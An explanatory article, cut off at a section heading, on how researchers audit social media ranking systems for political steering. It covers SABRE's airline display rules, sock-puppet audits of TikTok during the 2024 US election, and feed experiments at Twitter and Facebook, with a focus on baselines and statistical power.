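# Algorithm auditing and the statistical limits of detecting weak distributed steering

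## Ranking systems, steering and audits

A ranking system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as social media posts, search results, products or recommended videos. People look mostly at the top of a list, so the order affects what they read, buy and watch. The companies that run the largest systems disclose little about how they determine the order. An algorithm audit is an attempt to find out, usually from outside the company. The auditor feeds controlled inputs into the system and compares the results. Most auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, the company's logs or the model weights (the numbers that a trained model computes with).

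### How a feed comes about

The software begins by gathering candidates. For a feed these are typically recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts that similar users have engaged with; for a search page they are the indexed pages that match the query. This step cuts millions of items down to perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand. A trained model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to click on it, like it, reply to it, keep watching it or hide it. The software combines the predictions into one score, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

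score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the value the company assigns to that action. The software sorts the candidates by score and then usually applies further rules, such as limiting consecutive posts from one account or demoting material that breaks the platform's policies.

Small changes to the weights can reorder a feed. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and for post B the chances are 20% and 0.2%. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 20, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.24, so A comes first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.21, so B comes first. Posts that provoke arguments would tend to rank lower under the new weights, even without a rule that targets them.

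The probabilities are specific to each user, so personalisation can give two people who follow the same accounts different feeds. One person can also get different results from the same request made twice, because new items have arrived and the first request has become part of the user's history. Companies also run experiments that assign accounts to different versions of the software, and many systems mix in some random items to learn how users respond to them. Location, device and time of day may also affect the results. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, observed that programs which depend on personal data may never generate the same page twice. For an auditor, all this variation is noise, meaning differences between results that would appear even if the thing under study had no effect.

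### Steering needs a baseline

Here, steering means a systematic shift of exposures away from a stated baseline and towards some content, whether or not anyone intended it. An exposure is one item appearing to one account at one time.

The clause about intention matters because in some of the best-known cases nobody inside the company intended the steering. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders found that if they marked a video as a "response" to a popular news or political clip and used their own cleavage as the thumbnail, YouTube was more likely to recommend it to people who had just watched the clip. Sandvig and colleagues point out that the designers meant no harm and that many viewers may have been content with what they clicked on. They also admit that nobody had studied the consequences, so it is unknown how far the trick shifted YouTube's recommendations overall. Deliberate steering can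 also leave users satisfied. Someone who searches for a symptom may be as happy with Google's own health page as with a hospital's, but placing Google's page first harms Google's competitors.

The baseline is the ranking, or the share of exposures, from which the auditor measures the shift. A claim of bias has no definite meaning without one. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts in a user's feed are political. A chronological list of the accounts she follows would contain 12 per 100, and political posts make up 6 per 100 of everything on the platform. She has ticked a box asking for less politics, and last month's version of the software showed her 26 per 100. Her feed is steered towards politics relative to the chronological baseline, and more strongly so relative to the share of available content. It is probably also steered towards politics relative to her stated preference, though a ticked box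 does not give a number. Relative to last month's version, it is steered away from politics.

A chronological baseline appeals to auditors because it is easy to compute and leaves the company little discretion. It isn't neutral, since it favours accounts that post often and those that posted just before the user logged in, and a search page has no natural chronological version. The share of available content suits questions about whether a platform amplifies a topic or a party. However, somebody must decide what counts as available, including whether to count spam, posts in other languages and accounts the user has blocked, and outsiders can rarely see the full stock. The user's stated preferences come closest to the user's own interest, but they are the hardest to turn into a number because most people have stated very few. Comparison with an earlier version of the system is convenient for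 detecting a change, but it cannot reveal a bias that both versions share, and the content and the users will also have changed in between.

### The SABRE case

Regulators faced most of these difficulties forty years ago, over airline tickets. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on American and many other airlines. A screen held about seven lines, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), and agents were most likely to book the first flight listed, partly because it was often the best one for the customer and partly because of its position. American's staff called exploiting this "screen science". In an example from The Christian Science Monitor's *Buying airline tickets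 requires a sharp eye for computer 'bias'*, an agent who asked SABRE for flights from Chicago to Los Angeles would see mostly American's flights on the first screen. United and other airlines did the same on their own systems.

American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display and the market share it brought were "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, adopted rules in August 1984 that took effect that November. They barred the systems from using an airline's identity to select or order flights. They also imposed an early duty of algorithmic transparency. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Display of information* (2012), the rules required each system to give any person, on request, its current ranking criteria, the weight of each criterion and the specifications its programmers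 had used.

The 1984 rules removed the crudest bias but left room for other kinds. Some owners built biased secondary displays, which the rules did not cover. In March 1985 Dole (1985), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems*, announced that United, American and TWA had promised to end deliberate bias in their displays, which suggests that a fair amount of it had continued for several months under the rules. Owners could also choose ranking criteria that did not refer to any airline but still favoured their own flights. United's system, Apollo, gave heavy weight to the gap between the departure time a traveller asked for and the time a flight left. This ranked some connecting flights above more convenient flights that needed no change of aircraft, which helped Apollo's owners, whose networks relied on connections through hubs,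 and hurt Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express. American asked the regulator to curb other systems' use of total journey time as a ranking factor; its internal documents showed that this factor tended to move American's flights down.

Apollo's display was unbiased if the baseline was "no use of airline identity", but it was often biased if the baseline was the shortest or simplest journey. In the early 1990s, the Department of Transportation declined to prescribe a ranking formula, partly because it doubted that a single best order existed. In 1997 it settled for narrower requirements, such as making journey time a significant factor in selecting flights unless the display gave single-plane flights a preference.

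The size of the effect was also in dispute. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, discusses a 1983 analysis made for United. The analysis found that equipping a travel agent with Apollo instead of a competing airline's system raised United's revenue by 13%. United objected that this figure included sales it had only kept by not losing the agent to a competitor, which is in effect an argument about the baseline. GAO had the companies' submissions but still judged the evidence insufficient to estimate the extra revenue.

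The display rules lapsed on 31 July 2004, after the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems (Department of Transportation, *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations*, 2004). The current US rule uses the user's stated preferences as its baseline (Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Airline Information Systems*, 2016). It requires a flight search site to display most prominently the flights that best satisfy the criteria the user selected, and to disclose any preference based on an airline's identity. This works tolerably well for flights because a traveller can ask for the lowest fare or the fewest stops, but users of a social media feed make no comparable request.

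### Five kinds of audit

Disclosing the ranking formula would reveal less about a modern feed than it did about SABRE. Sandvig and colleagues argue that no company's code will contain a line that openly discriminates, and that harmful behaviour may arise only when the code runs on particular data. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. This is why researchers are interested in studying outputs.

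The model for doing so is older than the platforms. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began to test for racial discrimination by studying how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. Economists later took up the method. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study in which 38 trained testers, paired so that they differed in race or gender, bargained from a script at about 150 car dealerships; Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The matching is what allows an inference about cause, since the pair differ as little as possible in anything else. Sandvig and colleagues carried the idea over to online platforms and distinguished five designs:

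- Code audit: researchers obtain the ranking code and examine it.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers ask ordinary users what they saw, or collect their results with their consent, without changing what they do.
- Scraping audit: a script sends repeated requests to the platform and stores the answers, without imitating a user.
- Sock puppet audit: programs pose as users, through accounts whose traits and behaviour the researcher controls.
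- Crowdsourced audit: recruited people act as the testers and carry out the researcher's instructions.

Surveys of users and scraping, in their basic form, involve no random assignment, so they can show that two groups received different results but not why. Sock puppets give the researcher the most control, but the authors preferred crowdsourcing, largely because they feared that automated accounts would violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a paid human doing the same searches probably would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), written mainly for the British regulator Ofcom, adds a sixth design, in which auditors draw data through a programming interface that the platform provides. The institute also cautions that a sock puppet is at best a proxy for a real person's experience.

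### What a difference between two accounts can show

Every audit design produces noisy results, so the auditor has to judge whether a difference exceeds the noise. Suppose an auditor sets up two accounts that differ only in the user's stated age and records the first 100 posts each one receives. The younger account gets 15 political posts and the older one gets 19.

The null hypothesis is that age makes no difference, so both accounts receive political posts at the same underlying rate and the gap of four is due to chance. If that rate is about 17% and each post is an independent draw (a simplification, because posts in one feed depend on each other), two accounts treated identically would end up four or more posts apart about half the time, so the gap is very weak evidence that age matters.

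A false alarm occurs when the auditor declares a bias that does not exist. Auditors conventionally set the threshold for declaring a bias so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, which here requires a gap of at least 11 posts. A missed detection occurs when the auditor fails to detect a real bias, and power is the probability of detecting a bias of a given size. If the true rates are 15% and 19%, the power is only about 11%, because the gap between two samples of 100 posts would reach 11 in about that share of audits. About eight audits in nine would miss the bias.

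A confidence interval conveys the same uncertainty more usefully. For these two accounts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +14 percentage points. If auditors repeated this comparison many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot reject the null hypothesis. But it also extends to a difference of 14 points, which would mean the older account gets nearly twice as much politics as the younger one, so "no significant difference" in an audit of this size does not rule out a large bias.

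It is also compatible with a small one that reaches many people. Suppose a platform shows each user 100 posts a day, 15 of them political. Raising that figure to 45 for 1,000 users in one town adds 30,000 political exposures a day. Raising it from 15 to 16 for 10 million users adds 10 million. An auditor who compares 100 posts from an account in the town with 100 from an account elsewhere will detect the first change almost every time. The same test would flag the second change barely more often than it raises false alarms, even with an unaltered feed for comparison.

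## Sock-puppet audits

The auditor controls what each sock-puppet account watches and searches for, so if two groups of accounts get different recommendations, the difference probably comes from the histories the auditor gave them. In a typical audit, the auditor creates the accounts, trains them on chosen content, checks that the platform has inferred the intended profile, collects recommendations, labels them and tests a hypothesis.

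When Aarne (2022) audited TikTok for a master's thesis, *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, he found a lot of speculation about the platform's recommendations and very few controlled studies. There were many more by the 2024 US presidential election. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts around the election for *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, to see how recommendations respond to an interest in news and politics. A group at New York University Abu Dhabi ran an even more laborious audit over 27 weeks, which *Nature* published in May 2026. Its preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail what each step involves and shows how it can go wrong.

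### Creating the accounts

The accounts should differ only in the trait under study. From 30 April 2024 until early November, Ibrahim and colleagues set up 21 new TikTok accounts every week, each on its own Android phone and with a stated age between 22 and 24. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts received Republican training and three Democratic training. Three more in Georgia were untrained controls. An app faked each phone's GPS position, and the team routed the phones' traffic through its own servers because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of commercial services that disguise location.

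Reusing phones risks carry-over. If a phone retains some trace of last week's Republican account, this week's Democratic account starts with the wrong history. The team therefore reset every phone to factory settings between runs and installed TikTok only after setting the new location. This deals with traces on the phone, but an outside auditor cannot check what the company's servers have stored.

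Accounts also drop out. The team attempted 567 one-week runs and kept 323, the source of the "323 accounts" in press reports. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week, cut the longer record in each pair to the length of the shorter one, and discarded pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 recommended videos.

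Pairing balances the two groups, but the surviving accounts may still differ from the ones that failed. If TikTok tended to suspend accounts whose feeds had developed in a particular way, the remaining feeds would be a biased sample. The gaps in the data were also spread unevenly over the campaign. The Texas phones were offline from late July through August, when Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate.

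### Training them, and checking that it worked

Each trained account spent a day watching up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels on its assigned side, for one minute per video. The researchers had paired Republican and Democratic channels by followers and likes so that popularity would not differ between the two kinds of training. Some pairs matched closely, but others did not. For example, the Democratic politician Jeff Jackson and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro were 13.5 million apart on the team's combined measure.

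The Republican channels were also more often run by independent creators and the Democratic ones more often by officeholders, as the team acknowledges in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, its later account of the project. TikTok may therefore have responded to the type of creator as well as to the politics. Republican accounts also watched fewer training videos, about 310 to 320 on average compared with about 340 to 380 for Democratic accounts, because several Republican channels had published fewer than 50 videos. The team controlled for this difference in its comparisons. Without that control, the difference would have made a Republican skew harder to find if more training produces a stronger response.

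Training a sock-puppet account may not personalise its recommendations. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) had accounts passively watch a large number of partisan videos and found no meaningful political personalisation in their recommendations. They switched to a more active routine in which each account searched for a partisan channel by name, opened its page and watched ten videos, and did this for five channels a day over three days. From the videos on each account's For You page, TikTok's main feed, they judged that 17 of the 20 trained accounts had acquired the intended leaning.

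Dropping the other three makes sense if the question is how TikTok treats accounts it takes to be partisan. But it would overstate the effect of the viewing history itself, because it leaves out the cases in which that history had little effect. The check can also disturb the account, because TikTok videos play as soon as they load and so add to the viewing history that TikTok uses.

Ibrahim and colleagues relied on passive viewing, which did have an effect in their study. Both Republican and Democratic accounts received more content from their own side than the untrained accounts did. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their accounts on phones and played each video for a minute, while Yan and Wu used TikTok's website. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. If Yan and Wu had skipped the check after their pilot, they might well have reported that TikTok does not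 personalise comments by politics, when they had never produced partisan accounts.

This kind of problem helps explain why audits of YouTube were hard to reconcile. Haroon and co-authors, who used about 100,000 sock puppets, reported in 2023 that recommendations became more congenial to an account's politics as it moved along a chain of suggested videos. Problematic channels also became more common, especially for accounts trained on very right-wing content. The Abu Dhabi group's YouTube audit, also from 2023, found that political recommendations in the United States leaned left. Both findings can be true because the first audit measured how recommendations changed along a chain, while the second measured their overall political balance. In the same year, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand compared audit methods on YouTube directly, including whether to use logged-in accounts, which are costly to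 obtain, and found that the auditor's choices affect the recommendations. Findings about YouTube's algorithm therefore depend partly on how the auditor trains the accounts and chooses the next video.

### Collecting and labelling the recommendations

After a day's pause, Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts spent six days on the For You page. Each account watched ten videos at a time, for up to ten seconds each, then stopped for an hour and reloaded the app. In total, the accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos, 176,252 of them distinct.

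The accounts were new, which affects what TikTok recommended to them. It had only a day of viewing history to use, whereas most real users have months or years. The share of political videos jumped after training and then declined over the week, but it stayed above the control group's. The accounts watched every recommended video for the same short time regardless of its politics, so part of the decline may be TikTok's response to users who no longer seemed interested in political videos.

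The 176,252 videos were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used three large language models to classify the transcripts that TikTok had attached to 40,264 of them (23%). They reported that a large sample without transcripts had a similar partisan mix. Each model classified a transcript as political or not and, if political, as for or against either party or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. They counted 8,744 videos as political this way, but left out about a tenth of these because no majority agreed on a stance.

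Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts as a check, and the models' majority label for stance matched theirs 95.7% of the time. The F1 score for stance, a stricter measure that penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.78. A gap like this usually means more mistakes in the rarer categories. The method also does not capture anything conveyed by images or tone of voice, which is a limitation on a video platform.

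Labelling errors that affect both parties equally tend to shrink a measured difference, but errors that affect one party more than the other can create a false one. Suppose half of the political videos in every feed favour the account's party. If the models miss one in ten pro-Democratic videos and no pro-Republican ones, the auditor records 45% for Democratic accounts and 50% for Republican accounts, a gap of five percentage points even though the ranking is unbiased.

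The null hypothesis was that Republican and Democratic accounts receive content from their own side at the same rate. The researchers compared the groups in each state with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. Values above about 2 are significant at the usual 5% level, and the results were 5.8 in New York, 9.2 in Texas and 5.8 in Georgia. The researchers had registered their plan shortly before data collection ended and before they analysed the data, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable test afterwards. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, although treating many videos from one account as independent would exaggerate the evidence, a problem covered in a later section.

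### What the 11.5% and 7.5% figures mean

The published result is that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, and that Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposite side than Republican-trained accounts did. Both figures compare one group of accounts with the other. (The preprint gives 11.8% and 7.5% in its abstract and 11.5% and 8.0% in its introduction.)

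Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests* turned the figures into comparisons within each group. In its version, Republican accounts had an 11.5% higher chance of seeing more Republican than Democratic content, and Democratic accounts were 7.5% more likely to see Republican posts than Democratic ones. The second claim would mean that TikTok showed Democratic accounts more content from the other party than from their own, which the 7.5% figure does not measure.

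The wording is ambiguous, but these figures are almost certainly percentage points rather than relative percentages. The preprint defines bias as the difference between the two groups' recommendation rates. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time, a gap of 8.4 points. In a regression that controlled for engagement, location and week, Democratic accounts were 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to receive a video from the opposite side. A relative difference of 7.5% would be hard to reconcile with that ratio.

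In a hypothetical example where 40 of every 100 political videos shown to Democratic accounts favoured Democrats, the 11.5-point gap means that 51 or 52 of every 100 shown to Republican accounts favoured Republicans. If 15 of every 100 shown to Republican accounts in the same example favoured Democrats, then 22 or 23 of every 100 shown to Democratic accounts favoured Republicans. Political videos made up roughly a fifth of the distinct videos with transcripts, so the 11.5-point gap equals two or three of every 100 videos with transcripts.

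Most of the Republican skew came from videos that attacked a party, and it was much smaller among videos that praised one. Both groups of accounts saw more criticism of the other party than praise for their own. Democratic accounts were most likely to see opposing views on immigration, crime and foreign policy, and Republican accounts on abortion. Official campaign channels followed the same pattern, with about 27% of recommendations of Donald Trump's videos going to Democratic accounts and about 15% of recommendations of Kamala Harris's going to Republican ones.

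### Ranking or supply

A ranking system that applied the same rule to both parties could have produced this result. If creators upload more anti-Democratic videos than anti-Republican ones, or better ones, a neutral rule will show more of them. Of the distinct videos the models labelled, 1,949 were anti-Democratic and 1,177 were anti-Republican. But TikTok had already recommended all of these videos, so the counts don't independently measure what was available.

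The researchers looked for indirect evidence by building 48 models of what the political balance would be if TikTok recommended videos in proportion to public measures such as likes, comments, shares or followers, with and without a preference for recent videos. Most models predicted a lean towards the Democrats, and none came near the Republican lean they observed. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that Republican videos were more popular. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because a personalised feed depends on each user's predicted reactions, and public counts do not measure how 22-year-old Democrats would react to anti-Democratic videos.

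The team also considered a version of this in which Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans engage with Democratic ones, giving TikTok a reason to show Democrats more from the other side. The researchers classified comments on the political videos and found no sign of such a pattern. But none of the differences they report between the two parties' comment sections was statistically significant, and people who comment are a small and unusual part of the audience. Only TikTok can see when someone watches an infuriating video to the end without commenting.

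Their last argument is about hidden metrics in general. They calculate that to explain the whole gap, Republican videos would have to outperform Democratic ones on some hidden metric 9.4 times as strongly as they do on comments, likes, plays and shares combined. They consider this unlikely. They are probably right if the hidden metric behaves like a stronger version of the public ones, but the comparison is not very informative if the metric is a prediction specific to each user.

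According to ČT24's *TikTok při prezidentských volbách v USA stranil republikánům, ukázala analýza*, a report by Czech public television, the researchers say their data cannot show whether the imbalance came from TikTok's internal rules, differences in the available content or some other dynamic on the platform. In the terms used here, the audit found steering relative to a baseline of equal treatment for the two groups, but did not establish steering relative to the available content. It also provides no evidence of intent.

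In a later project, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested the claim that TikTok secretly suppresses political content. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour and adjusted for each creator's number of followers. This design tracks videos instead of viewers, so it needs no sock puppets. It makes supply easier to account for, but audience taste remains a problem because view counts still combine what TikTok showed people with what they chose to keep watching.

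### The objection that bots are not users

TikTok dismissed the *Nature* study as an "artificial experiment with fake accounts" that does not reflect how people use the app. The company said real users watch a wide variety of content and can control what they see with more than a dozen tools. Talal Rahwan, one of the study's senior authors, replied that the finding went beyond reinforcement, because Democratic accounts saw significantly more anti-Democratic content than Republican accounts saw anti-Republican content.

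Rahwan's reply addresses the suggestion that TikTok was merely giving people what they want, but it does not quite meet the company's objection that the accounts were unlike people. A Democrat who dislikes anti-Democratic videos can swipe past them within a second or tell TikTok that she is not interested, while the bots watched them for as long as any other video. Her feed might therefore lose these videos quickly, or it might fill up with them if she tends to stop and argue. The audit cannot show which would happen, and Rahwan and his coauthors accept that their accounts capture only the earliest stage of a user's time on the platform.

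TikTok's objection that the accounts behaved artificially does not by itself explain why the Republican and Democratic accounts fared differently, since both groups were fake and watched recommended videos in the same mechanical way. The objection does cast doubt on the size of the effect on real people. I would treat the 11.5 points as an estimate of how TikTok responded to a day of one-sided viewing followed by a week in which the accounts showed no preference. Some researchers now have language models choose how an account reacts to each video, which addresses part of this problem.

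The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that they had begun to see more pro-Trump content and more content from their own side. This fits the audit, but the questions were about changes over the previous year, not the gap between two groups at one time. Republicans' and Democrats' answers did not differ significantly on one open-ended question about whether their feeds overall had shifted towards Republican or Democratic content.

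### What an audit of about 25 accounts can claim

Most auditors cannot keep 21 phones running for half a year. *Algorithms and Democracy* (Räsänen, Lehtonen et al., 2026) reports a much smaller audit, commissioned by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, ran 24 accounts posing as people aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania. Each account first showed no particular interest in politics, then followed the major parties and lingered on political posts, and finally showed interest in only the left or only the right. Researchers coded 1,719 political posts by hand. Of the 1,151 they could place politically, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist.

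Right-wing posts appeared more than twice as often as left-wing ones. Politis' *Study Finds TikTok, Instagram And X Push More Right-Wing Content* incorrectly reported that they appeared 58% more often.

Accounts that had signalled an interest in the left saw 182 right-wing posts and 59 left-wing ones. Right-wing posts outnumbered left-wing posts in seven of their 12 sessions. If each session had been equally likely to lean either way, seven or more would have leaned right about 39% of the time. The large right-wing total comes from a few sessions with a great many such posts, and because posts within one session are not independent, the total is weaker evidence of a rightward lean than it appears.

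The overall 58% has a similar weakness. More than half of the 1,719 posts came from X, so the average depends mostly on one platform. Romanian feeds were an exception, showing mostly centrist content, much of it from the government. There appear to have been two accounts per platform in each country in the main audit, plus another two per platform in a repeat limited to Finland. With so few accounts, a difference between TikTok in France and Instagram in Romania, for example, could simply be a difference between individual feeds.

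Räsänen and colleagues say that the result suggests "disproportionate amplification of right-wing perspectives regardless of user preferences". Elsewhere they say it is unclear whether such patterns come from the algorithm, a skewed supply or users' own preferences, and the evidence supports only this more careful statement. The audit did not measure supply, and it counted recommended posts together with posts from accounts the sock puppets followed. It does establish that an account can signal an interest in the left and still receive mostly right-wing content, since one clear case is enough to show this.

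A survey that accompanied the audit had more mixed results. Of 3,063 people aged 18 to 29 in the three countries, 29% thought their feeds leaned left and 25% thought they leaned right. Yet about 40% of those strongly on the left said that what they saw matched their views very poorly, compared with 8% of those strongly on the right. The researchers suggest that the survey and audit differed partly because respondents had long-standing, personalised feeds, which new accounts lack.

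Yan and Wu ran an audit of about the same size on TikTok comments, but they asked a narrower question, which suits a small audit better. They used 17 validated accounts, nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning, and five untrained ones. Every account opened the same 65 videos about the 2024 election, so differences in the supply of videos could not affect the result. The videos all came from politically neutral channels and had plenty of comments from both sides.

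The audit compared the comments shown to left-leaning and right-leaning accounts by content and by order. The measure of content was the Jaccard distance, the fraction of all distinct comments in two sets that appear in only one of them. Two lists of 25 comments that share 24 have a distance of 2/26, or 0.077. The average across groups was below 0.08, so left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same comments. The measure of order was the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring comments needed to turn one list into the other, scaled for length. A quarter of the videos showed high divergence on this second measure.

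Two accounts with the same politics will also see somewhat different orders, so the authors compared differences between the groups with differences inside them. The 17 partisan accounts form 136 pairs, 64 on the same side and 72 on opposite sides. For each video, the test they used (Analysis of Similarities) ranks all the pairs from most to least alike and calculates

R = (average rank of opposite-side pairs − average rank of same-side pairs) ÷ (half the number of pairs)

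R is near 0 if politics makes no difference and 1 if every opposite-side pair differs more than every same-side pair. Shuffling the political labels many times shows how large R would get by chance. The comparison therefore accounts for ordinary noise, which a simple count of left-wing and right-wing posts does not.

With this test, Yan and Wu found that the order of comments differed significantly more between political groups than within them on some videos but not all. An audit of this size can detect a strong effect, but 17 accounts could easily be too few to detect a small reordering, so the videos without a significant result may still have had one. Some of the significant results may also be false positives, because 65 tests at the 5% level would produce about three even if politics had no effect on comment order. The evidence is weakest on whether TikTok moves agreeable comments towards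 the top, since it comes from an exploratory look at five videos and the pattern did not appear in all of them.

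## Counterfactual-exposure audits

In a counterfactual-exposure audit, the auditor compares what an account saw with what the same account would have seen if one thing had been different. She can change the feed, for example by replacing the platform's ranking with a chronological list. She can change the user's behaviour, such as which videos they click on. Or she can keep the behaviour fixed and change one attribute the platform can see, such as the user's stated age.

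An account has only one history, so the auditor cannot observe what it would otherwise have been shown and needs a substitute. Platforms can assign users to different feeds at random, which makes the groups alike on average. Outside auditors usually collect two feeds from one user at about the same time, or run several accounts that follow identical instructions. The reliability of the result depends mostly on how good the substitute is.

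### Amplification ratio and lift

Researchers describe the gap between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in relative or absolute terms. If a type of post makes up a share r₁ of the algorithmic feed and r₀ of the chronological one, then

amplification ratio = (r₁ ÷ r₀ − 1) × 100%

lift = r₁ − r₀

Suppose a user sees 4 toxic posts per 100 in her chronological feed and 6 per 100 in her algorithmic one. The amplification ratio is +50% and the lift is 2 percentage points. If political posts rise from 40 to 46 per 100, the ratio is only +15%, but the lift is 6 points, so the algorithm adds three times as many political posts as toxic ones. The ratio is the better measure of how strongly a system favours a type of content, but the lift better shows how much more of it people see. The ratio also becomes unstable when the content is rare, and it is undefined on a day when the chronological feed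 contains no toxic posts.

The order of averaging also matters. Suppose toxic posts rise from 2% to 4% of one account's feed and stay at 10% of another's. The average of the two relative changes is +50%, but the average share rises from 6% to 7%, a relative change of about +17%. Averaging the relative changes gives a lot of weight to accounts whose share starts near zero.

X's algorithmic feed, For You, includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while its chronological feed, Following, does not. A difference between the feeds on either measure may therefore come from the wider pool of posts as well as from the order in which X ranks them.

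### Comparisons run by the platforms

Twitter could make this comparison on a very large scale because it had randomly assigned about 2 million users to a reverse-chronological feed. In 2022, Huszár and co-authors, a team of Twitter staff and academics, used this group to define their version of the amplification ratio, which was how much more likely people were to see a given set of tweets with the algorithm than without it. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), Huszár's team found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

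Random assignment addresses the supply problem in the TikTok audit, because both groups drew on the same stock of tweets. But it doesn't show what Twitter would be like without an algorithm, because users in the chronological group still saw retweets from people they followed, most of whom used the algorithmic feed.

In the other well-known comparison, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed around the 2020 US election. On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Because they spent substantially less time on the platforms, the share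 of untrustworthy content could rise by more than the number of such posts a person saw. A later section covers the experiment's measurements of attitudes.

On exposure, then, Facebook's algorithm appeared to protect users from untrustworthy content. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, give the size of the effect as a 40.9% lower share in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (With the algorithmic feed as the baseline, the same gap is an increase of 69%.)

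### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi and colleagues objected that the algorithmic feed in the experiment was not Facebook's normal one. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The changes were intended to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud, and the paper on the experiment did not report them. In a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November.

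By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain between a fifth and a half of the gap between the two feeds. Suppose the algorithmic feed contained 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the changes cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 78 without them. If the cut began only on 3 November, a little under halfway through, it would have been 68. In both cases, the algorithmic feed would still have contained fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed.

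The true range is wider because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

The algorithm also changed on dates other than 3 November. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure demoted posts in proportion to the estimated probability that they were hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Meta withdrew this measure in early December, after withdrawing another, aimed at posts with keywords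 about voter fraud, on 30 November. The experiment therefore averaged over several versions of the algorithm, and the dates and effects of most of the changes are still not public.

According to Jackson, the researchers stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper also said that the results might differ under another ranking system. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate as a description of Facebook in late 2020, but a weaker defence of broader claims about Facebook's algorithm, because readers could not have known how unusual the comparison feed was. The editors of *Science*, which published the paper, wrote that the emergency measures may have affected its conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

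The argument later widened to the research partnership behind the study. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta had said it could not restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer rejected the charge that such research had given industry partners control over how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

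*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which covers all active US adults on the two platforms, found that average users saw relatively little from untrustworthy sources and that exposure was highly concentrated. Differences in the average feed, such as the 40.9% difference, may therefore mostly reflect changes for a small minority of users.

### Two feeds from the same user

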